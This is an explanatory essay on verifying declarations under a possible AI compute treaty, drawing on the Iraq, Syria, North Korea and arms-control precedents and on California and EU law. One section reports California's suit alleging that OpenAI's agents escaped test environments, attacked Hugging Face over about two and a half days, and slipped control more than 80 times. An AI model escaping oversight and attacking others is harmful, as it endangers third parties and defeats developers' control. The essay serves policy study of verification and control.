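In November 2002 the UN Security Council decided that Iraq was already in material breach of its duty to disarm, and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to declare all aspects of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. Under paragraph 4 of the Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with, and cooperate fully in" carrying out the resolution would be a further material breach. The first "and" mattered because the United States regarded material breaches as grounds for using force.

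The day before the deadline, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the vice president's lawyer that "and" in the resolution meant "or", so a false declaration alone would be a further material breach. In *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), the office argued that if the resolution required both conditions, Iraq could have filed a truthful declaration and then attacked the inspectors without committing a further material breach. The office also cited a UN press release that described any false statement or omission as a further material breach.

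The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, publicly disagreed. He told the BBC that there would have to be both omissions and a failure to comply and cooperate with inspectors, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Iraq report not grounds for war says Straw*.

The American lawyers were right that Straw's reading left a strange gap, but they exaggerated in writing that it would make most of the resolution meaningless. Under his reading, paragraphs 11 and 12 still required the chief inspectors to report any interference or failure to disarm, and the Council to meet when they did. The singular wording "a further material breach" also fits his reading slightly better. Dorf noted in *Is Iraq in "Material Breach" of Its Obligations Under the U.N. Resolution?* (2003) that the resolution did not define a material breach.

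The disagreement mattered less once the two governments accused Iraq of both. By February 13, 2003, Straw was calling the conclusion that Iraq was in further material breach "inescapable", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*. The draft second resolution, which CBS News printed, repeated the "and". The Council never voted on the draft, so it never decided which reading was correct. An AI treaty can avoid the problem by listing the acts that count as breaches and stating that each one is a breach on its own.

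Governments dismissed Iraq's 12,000-page declaration with more confidence than the evidence justified. Some criticism was specific. Blix, who by then led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, pointed out that Iraq had left out information on imports of material for growing bacteria, according to the Iraq Inquiry. But the British government's Joint Intelligence Committee also objected that Iraq had not answered the claims in Britain's own dossier on its weapons. The committee concluded in *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002) that the new material found so far did not change its views. It was judging the declaration partly against its own mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons.

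Inspectors also could not account for weapons material that Iraq claimed to have destroyed. MEED's *Iraq delivers weapons declaration* reported that Blix thought there should be records, since producing mustard gas was not like making marmalade. That was reasonable, but missing records do not prove that the material still exists. Unexplained compute use at a data center has the same weakness as evidence, because it may reflect a secret training run or only bad bookkeeping.

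After the invasion of March 2003, an American-led team searched Iraq. David Kay, its first leader, told the US Senate in January 2004 that Iraq had concealed hundreds of activities it should have reported, and that large stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons were very unlikely to have existed. The team's final report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq's declaration was therefore false or incomplete in many respects, but the governments that inferred hidden stockpiles from its gaps were mistaken.

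Iraq's own declaration revealed one substantive violation, a type of missile that had flown farther in tests than the permitted 150 kilometers. Inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy these missiles, and it had destroyed dozens by the time the war began.

### Syria's amended declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, formed a team that checked the declaration against samples, documents and interviews. Syria then added items it had left out, including a factory for the poison ricin. By 2021 it had amended the declaration 17 times, and in late 2024 the team still considered 19 of the 26 problems it had raised unresolved.

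Syria itself supplied much of the proof, since each facility it added to its declaration showed that the previous version had been incomplete. But Syria could use amendments to concede only what inspectors had already found, and the OPCW was slow to impose consequences. In July 2020 its executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the problems with its declaration. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended its voting rights.

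In October 2017, investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April, which the government denied. If the investigators were right, Syria had either left sarin or its ingredients out of its declaration or made more afterwards, but the attack alone could not show which. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been connected with the chemical weapons program.

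### How much a falsehood reveals

A party may lie for reasons unrelated to any forbidden activity. A company may be protecting a commercial secret, an army may be running classified simulations, or a government may want its rivals to overestimate it. How much a proven falsehood should raise the verifier's suspicion therefore depends on how often otherwise compliant parties file false declarations.

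Suppose 1 percent of parties are hiding a forbidden training run and 80 percent of those file a false declaration, while 4 percent of the other parties file one for other reasons. A proven falsehood then raises the chance of a hidden run from 1 percent to about 17 percent. That would justify asking to see the party's chips, but not accusing it of training a forbidden model. If only 0.4 percent of the parties without a hidden run filed false declarations, the chance would be about 67 percent. Clear forms and easy corrections reduce honest errors, which makes the remaining falsehoods stronger evidence of a hidden run.

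The consequences of a false declaration should also match what the verifier has proved. A treaty could require more frequent inspections, continuous metering at the company's sites and an explanation of what the chips were used for. It should not automatically impose the penalty for exceeding the compute cap.

### From discrepancy to finding

Verifiers expect discrepancies. Blix told the Security Council that reporting errors were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up. The IAEA's dispute with North Korea and the European Commission's procedure for AI companies follow similar steps. As presented on the Commission's pages, *Article 91* of the AI Act (requests for information) and *Article 101* (fines) cover most of the European procedure.

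| Step | IAEA and North Korea | Commission and an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Questions and more samples from July 1992 | An optional dialogue, then a formal request with a deadline and a warning of fines |
| Chance to correct or explain | Meetings until February 1993, which resolved some minor points | The company sees the preliminary findings and can respond |
| Further access | Formal request for a special inspection on February 9, 1993 | Access to the model for an evaluation |
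| Decision | Vote by the board on April 1, 1993 | A decision by the Commission, which the EU's Court of Justice can review |

The North Korean case took about nine months from the first discrepancies to the finding. In that time, a data center with 100,000 H100s could complete nine consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP each. An AI treaty would need deadlines in days, such as a week to answer a query and another to correct the declaration. The verifier should be able to secure logs and stored checkpoints as soon as it sends the query, because a party could otherwise delete them during the correction period.

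A query can also reveal to a dishonest party what the verifier knows. If the verifier began by showing the company the meter readings for its 40,000 chips, the company could admit to those chips and keep quiet about others. The verifier should first ask the company to confirm how it used all its chips in March and April, and show it the readings only after it answers. The final decision should still rest on evidence that the company has had a chance to dispute.

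A party that corrects an error in its declaration before anyone asks about it should face little or no penalty, because otherwise it would have a reason to leave the error in place. If the party corrects the error only after a query, the record should still show that the original declaration was false. The treaty body should keep every version, so that a party can't amend its declaration repeatedly and have each amendment treated as a first mistake.

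#### When refusing access is a breach

A party can prevent the verifier from proving a declaration false by keeping it out. The treaty should therefore make refusing required access a breach, an option that Baker and colleagues mention. North Korea's agreement obliged it to cooperate, and Blix told the Security Council that its failure to help clear up the discrepancies was non-compliance. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding access to a model.

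Because a refusal is easy to prove, a hostile government could request access just to provoke one. It could also use the visits to spy. The treaty should require the verifier to state which discrepancy a visit could resolve. The IAEA could do this in North Korea because it was looking for particular waste at two named places. It also offered arrangements to protect military secrets, but did not accept that military sites were exempt from inspection. An AI verifier could likewise let a data center's operator cover screens and hide unrelated equipment, provided the inspectors could still count the chips and read the meter.

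### False statements under California and EU law

Domestic laws already penalize false statements by AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

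The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who believed a false statement but had not bothered to check it may have acted in good faith but would not have acted reasonably. The exception was a late concession. An analysis by the California Assembly lists it among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum of $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers.

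In the EU, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Carelessness is enough, as it effectively is in California. The company remains fully responsible for answers its lawyers send. A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single false statement under California's SB 53. Separate EU rules cover misleading information given to national authorities, with a lower maximum that starts at €7.5 million, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*.

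The EU's wording suits a treaty better in one respect, because it expressly covers incomplete answers. A company that truthfully describes four of its five data centers has given an incomplete answer, so the verifier does not have to argue about whether the omission was misleading. California's good-faith exception suits a treaty less well, because a foreign verifier would have to investigate what a company's executives believed and what they had checked, and the company's government might refuse to help.

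### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls several of the company's assurances misleading. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to keep them from breaking out and causing damage. The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

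To rebut these assurances, the state cites the attack itself, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

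The complaint's title page cites two statutes, neither of which is SB 53. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Under its ban on fraudulent practices, courts ask whether the public was likely to be deceived, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. Because the law covers any unlawful business practice, the state can also use it to enforce other laws. The second statute lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, here the danger that the state says OpenAI's testing poses to others.

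*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

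No court has yet decided whether the assurances were false. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, but a security failure doesn't prove that an earlier statement about security was untrue when the company made it. The state will need the exact wording and dates of the assurances, and evidence of what OpenAI was doing at the time. "Constant oversight" may be the easiest assurance to disprove, because one unmonitored test would contradict it. "Robust" monitoring is harder to disprove, since OpenAI could argue that even a robust system sometimes fails. Other labs have the same problem, which may bear on whether OpenAI was careless but doesn't make the assurances true.

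### Two draft declarations

The company with the 40,000 chips might prefer to sign something like this:

> During the reporting period, the company carried out no significant training on its idle capacity and maintained appropriate oversight of its facilities.

A meter reading of 28 megawatts would not contradict this statement. The company could say that busy chips are not idle capacity, that the work was testing rather than training, or that it was not significant. A treaty body should reject such a declaration and require one like this:

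> From 00:00 UTC on March 1 to 24:00 UTC on April 30, 2027, the 40,000 H100 chips listed by serial number in Annex A remained in Hall 3 of the data center named in Annex B. They received no electrical power except during the maintenance listed in Annex C, which totaled less than 2,000 chip-hours. Annex D lists every site where the company and its affiliates controlled more than 100 H100-equivalents, owned or rented, at any time in this period.

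Each part of this declaration exposes the company to a different contradiction.

| What the company declares | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| The listed chips stayed in Hall 3 | One of the serial numbers turns up at another site |
| They received no power | A meter on the chips' own supply shows sustained use outside the maintenance periods |
| Maintenance took less than 2,000 chip-hours | Job logs or meter readings that add up to more |
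| Annex D lists every site | A cloud invoice for 500 H100s at a site that is not on the list |

The second declaration is longer, but a company that keeps proper records could complete it easily. It also limits what the company has to reveal, because it doesn't describe any model, customer or training method. If the verifier found 28 megawatts flowing to those chips, the company could no longer claim that the declaration was true, though it could still claim that the meter was faulty or that someone had made an honest mistake.

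## Choosing obligations that can be checked

Drafters can make a falsehood easier to prove by wording a declaration precisely, and the wording of the obligation behind it matters just as much. Suppose two rival governments want to stop each other from carrying out large training runs in secret. They could write this aim into a treaty in at least three ways:

- **Cap.** No party shall carry out, or allow on its territory, a training run above 10^26 FLOP.
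- **Declaration and inspection.** Each party shall declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP at least 30 days before it starts, declare every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, and admit inspectors to any site within 24 hours of a request.
- **Audited disclosure.** Each party shall require every company with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to publish every two weeks how much of its computing went to training, and to let an approved auditor check the figures.

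Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement of the first kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. Daley analyzes the second kind, a treaty that bans large training runs unless a party declares them and allows monitoring. The third resembles the compute disclosures that the AI Futures Project proposed for companies.

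| | Cap | Declaration and inspection | Audited disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must establish | No run in the country exceeded the cap | The lists of runs and sites are true and complete | Each company's figures match its records, and no company is missing |
| What a clean result would establish | Probably no run above the cap, if the search was likely to find one | The declared runs were as described, and there were probably no others | The listed companies spent roughly the declared share on training |
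| What a cheater could still do | Use a hidden site, or pass off one run as several | Use a hidden site | Use government chips, stay below the company threshold, or hide a run within the audit's margin of error |
| The easiest breach to prove | A run whose own records show that it exceeded the cap | A missing site, a false declaration or a refusal to admit inspectors | A missing report, or a figure that the logs contradict |

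Verifying the cap requires almost the same search as verifying the duty to declare, because a secret run above 10^26 FLOP breaches both. But the duty to declare gives the verifier more ways to prove a breach. For example, finding 5,000 H100s at a site missing from the list would prove a breach of that duty but not of the cap.

Audited disclosure takes the least work to verify, but it also establishes the least. A company with 9,900 H100-equivalents would not have to report and could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 292 days. The disclosed figures would also leave out an army's data center.

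A stricter rule can also be easier to check than a looser one. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares a limit on the size of training runs with a rule that monitored chips may only run permitted, finished models. Under the second rule, the verifier doesn't have to measure a run, because any training is a violation. Lui thinks a size limit is arguably harder to check but would let some training continue, and warns against putting most technical and political effort into the stricter rule. If governments agreed to pause training now, David (in Somerville) thinks they would probably have to close data centers and check compliance by other means, such as inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would make such a treaty less disruptive by letting the data centers reopen.

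### The case for procedural duties

Rival governments have no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of that range. Inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, and experts on both sides could check the measurement against an objective standard. The paper argues that no comparable method can detect an AI system's potential for harm in advance. Scher and Thiergart faced the same problem. They would ideally have studied a treaty that allowed only models with an approved safety argument, but they thought the field understood safety too poorly, so they used a threshold on training computation as a proxy.

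Procedural duties are useful even when nobody knows the right limit. Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules and those that wait may leave society exposed. California's SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later policies can use. A treaty could do the same between states. A poor threshold for declarations would produce too many reports or too few, whereas a poor cap could halt harmless work or permit dangerous work.

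However, a procedural duty is easy to check only if the required statement has a definite meaning. Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare whether they trained a model on certain virology papers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that there is no sharp answer to whether a text is "in" the training data, and that developers can get around rules based on matching strings of words. A developer could have another model paraphrase the papers, train on the paraphrases and truthfully declare that it found no match. The statements also have to be checked, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

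### What easily checked duties leave out

Governments that choose obligations because they can check them may leave the main danger untouched. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the weapons they could monitor. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that large warships took years to build, typically in the open, so spies and newspapers could track compliance with the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. The treaties suppressed naval competition until the mid-1930s. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, partly because civil aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and the powers never agreed on such limits. They spent less on large warships but kept arming in other ways.

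Substantive limits are not always harder to check than procedures. The naval treaties set substantive limits, and they worked for a time because battleships are large, slow to build and hard to hide. A training run on 100,000 chips shares some of these features, but AI research mostly does not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. A government could declare every large run while its researchers found ways to get the same abilities from smaller ones. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without another training run if it uses more computing while answering questions.

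The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects more broadly that Washington and Beijing are both wrong to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology for which countries compete to secure computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason to expect governments to resist caps, because a cap would also restrict their economies. It is a weaker argument against checking limits on computing, since inspectors can count chips whatever their strategic purpose.

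A party can comply with a duty to declare and still build something dangerous. But a limit that nobody can check restrains only the parties that choose to obey it, and puts them at a disadvantage if a rival cheats. Declarations and inspections are the better choice if governments fear surprise. If they fear the model itself, they also need a limit, even though they may have to wait for a way to check it.

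### Preparing for a later limit

While only procedural duties apply, each one can shorten that wait by putting in place something a later cap would need. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

| Duty today | What it leaves behind | Use under a later cap |
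|---|---|---|
| Declare all large data centers and their chips | A dated inventory | The starting figure for compute accounting |
| Keep job logs, and hashes of checkpoints and training data | Records that the party can't rewrite unnoticed | Re-execution of runs from before and after the cap |
| Let inspectors supervise recordings of permitted work | A trusted sample of normal power use | A baseline for detecting hidden training |
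| Admit routine inspections | Trained inspectors and agreed ways to protect secrets | Faster visits with fewer disputes |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the declarations that parties make on joining to bring most existing chips under control, so that searches can concentrate on those still hidden. Kimpson's training detector learns from a recording, which needs supervision because an operator can corrupt it without the detector's later behavior revealing the corruption. An incomplete recording is easier to notice. When Kimpson left out idle time, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of permitted idle time. Inspectors who attended the recording could help keep hidden training out of it, even if the parties had not agreed on a cap.

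Nuclear testing provides a precedent for trying out verification before a treaty takes effect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. A group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and trying out a monitoring system for the later ban on all tests. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI and suggests short cycles of testing, which could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises.

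Several proposals call for work on verification to start now. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) urges technical preparation even when an agreement seems unlikely. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia fund research and support voluntary trials of monitoring equipment in working data centers. Engineers also need to know what governments want to check. Amodo, which is building monitoring equipment, explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that some of its tools can check a few different rules while others suit only one claim.

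Inspections would also need staff. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. An AI inspectorate could not train enough people for inspections on that scale in the weeks after a cap took effect.

Governments might stop at the first step. A treaty could reduce this risk by including the cap from the beginning but suspending it until joint trials showed that the verifier could detect a run of that size with an agreed probability. The treaty would also need a deadline for the trials, because a party that disliked the cap could otherwise prolong them forever.

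### Openness and secrecy

Inspectors who check compliance also see other things, and Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. In their theory, two sides can make a deal only if some level of access gives a high enough chance of detecting cheating without revealing information that gives the inspecting side too large a military advantage.

They express the first condition as an inequality. If the discount for delay is left out, a government has no reason to cheat when

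(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded, and k is the program's cost. G is how much better off the government would be after succeeding than after getting caught. S is the most the deal can offer the government for complying, which the government loses if the deal collapses.

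Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is then 5, and the left side reaches 5 when τ is about 17 percent. If G rises to 200, τ has to be about 94 percent. Deterring a rival that expects a decisive advantage from a secret model therefore requires much more intrusive monitoring. The theory also assumes that everyone learns of a successful program at once, but a government could keep a finished AI model secret. In that case, only detection would end the deal, and the required τ in the first example would rise to 25 percent.

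Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a conflict between the two conditions. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and Saddam lived in some of the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspections to protect Saddam, although earlier investigators thought Saddam wanted to keep Iran and domestic enemies guessing about Iraq's weapons. On either explanation, Iraq's refusals were weak evidence that it had weapons to hide. A treaty that makes refusing access a breach should therefore give the host another way to show that it is complying.

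The negotiators of the INF Treaty found a way to check compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States accepted that risk to protect its own secrets.

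Checks on AI could expose a lot of sensitive information, because the same data center may train a company's products, serve its customers and work for an intelligence agency. According to Daley, a monitor checking the size of a training run might learn, for example, how quickly a country can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security.

The three treaty wordings differ in how much they reveal, and the duty that is easiest to check may reveal the most. Under a cap, a party has to reveal only that no run exceeded it, provided the other parties can check this without seeing the underlying records. A duty to declare runs gives a rival their dates and sizes by design. Published disclosures show everyone how a company divides its computing.

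The choice of verifier also matters. The Lowy Institute's article argues that a country with leading AI companies might use inspections to spy on rivals or be too lenient with its own companies, while Australia has no such companies to favor. But it concedes that China would not regard Australia, an American ally, as neutral.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that AI makes the conflict between openness and secrecy self-reinforcing. A country that fears spying limits the data it provides, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Politicians and officials who oppose the treaty use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof. That proof requires more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying.

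Better analysis of monitoring data helps detect violations, but it could also make agreement harder because it reveals more than countries intended to disclose. Software that spots a forbidden training run could also use a series of routine reports to work out how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A country must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data its rival has stored.

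Better monitoring technology has sometimes made arms control agreements easier to reach. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without entering its territory. The sensor in the INF Treaty also made agreement easier. Daley accepts that new technology can let states verify more while intruding less, but sees this as only half of its effect.

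Confidential checking is the best test of Daley's argument. An article in Lawfare presents the hopeful view that cryptography could let the United States and China verify compliance without revealing their secrets. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants independent checks that don't expose model parameters or trade secrets. Harack and colleagues describe how this could work. Chips or network equipment would produce hashes of the data and code. The declaring party would later send the encrypted originals to a neutral data center that the parties built and guarded together. Computers there would check that the originals matched the hashes, test them against the rules and release only the result.

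If this worked, checks on declared computing would unintentionally disclose much less. A country with 50 large data centers would release one answer per center each month, or 600 a year. Nearly all would be "compliant", and even very good software could infer little from them. The parties could also delete the hashes after an agreed period, so that future systems would have less to analyze.

Confidential checking would help much less with the search for undeclared computing, because satellite images, staff interviews and challenge inspections reveal more than the answer to one question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents advances in cryptographic proofs that a response came from a particular model, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But even a perfect proof of this kind would give no information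 about chips that were not used to produce the response. Installing and guarding the monitoring equipment would also show inspectors how many chips a site has and how it is laid out.

Daley's feedback loop is therefore most convincing for completeness and least convincing for correctness. Daley wants designers to measure what each method reveals beyond whether a party complied, including what someone could learn by combining it with other data. The article cites an experiment that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but does not present this as proof that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. It also notes that cryptography can't determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept.

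### How soon the methods could be ready

Two reports that share an author, Miles Brundage, describe the technical methods for verifying rules on data-center computing as inadequate today but potentially adequate later. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify such rules within a few years if they made serious efforts, but expect AI computing to remain largely unverifiable if governments lack the political will to build the system. Baker and colleagues expect parties to be able to evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, and they give no date.

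The report by Harack and colleagues is more hopeful than the one by Baker and colleagues even though it addresses a harder problem, so differences in scope do not explain its optimism. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models efficiently across many small data centers, and that a given amount of computing will soon produce much more capable models. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

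Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the engineering than Baker and colleagues. They think companies could design, build and install monitoring equipment outside the chips in perhaps as little as several months of focused work, while new security features inside chips would take years. But they acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of monitoring network traffic on a large scale. Baker and colleagues give more weight to such questions and list unsolved problems for every technical method. For example, they want tests that can recognize data and code designed to fool re-execution.

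One of the two systems that Harack and colleagues propose relies on security features already in chips, but their report lists those features' resistance to very sophisticated attacks as a research topic. Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace chips whose security proves inadequate. If today's features can't withstand a state's hackers, governments would have to rely on the second system, which needs new network equipment.

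The reports also differ on how much to rely on human evidence. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work as three of their six layers of verification. They think these could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from personnel too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. A government that trusts its informants could therefore sign earlier than one that insists on technical proof.

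*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Its 12 authors include specialists from China and the United States. Going by the ordinary meaning of these terms, a visit by inspectors would be oversight-based, a zero-knowledge proof would be proof-based, and a network tap would be infrastructure-based. The paper makes no forecast, but notes that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.

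*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as ready to use now, though they require many people and don't provide continuous monitoring. A treaty could therefore begin with inspections and add other methods as they mature. But one country may reject a method the other designed, even if both consider it mature, so Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both trust.

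Trials could settle part of the disagreement. Daley wants teams to try to evade the proposed systems under conditions agreed beforehand, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. For example, one team could hide training runs in a working data center while another looked for them. If the second team caught 50 independent attempts in a row, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of evading detection would be about 6 percent per attempt. That figure would apply only to the methods the first team had tried, and each government would still have to decide whether 6 percent was low enough.
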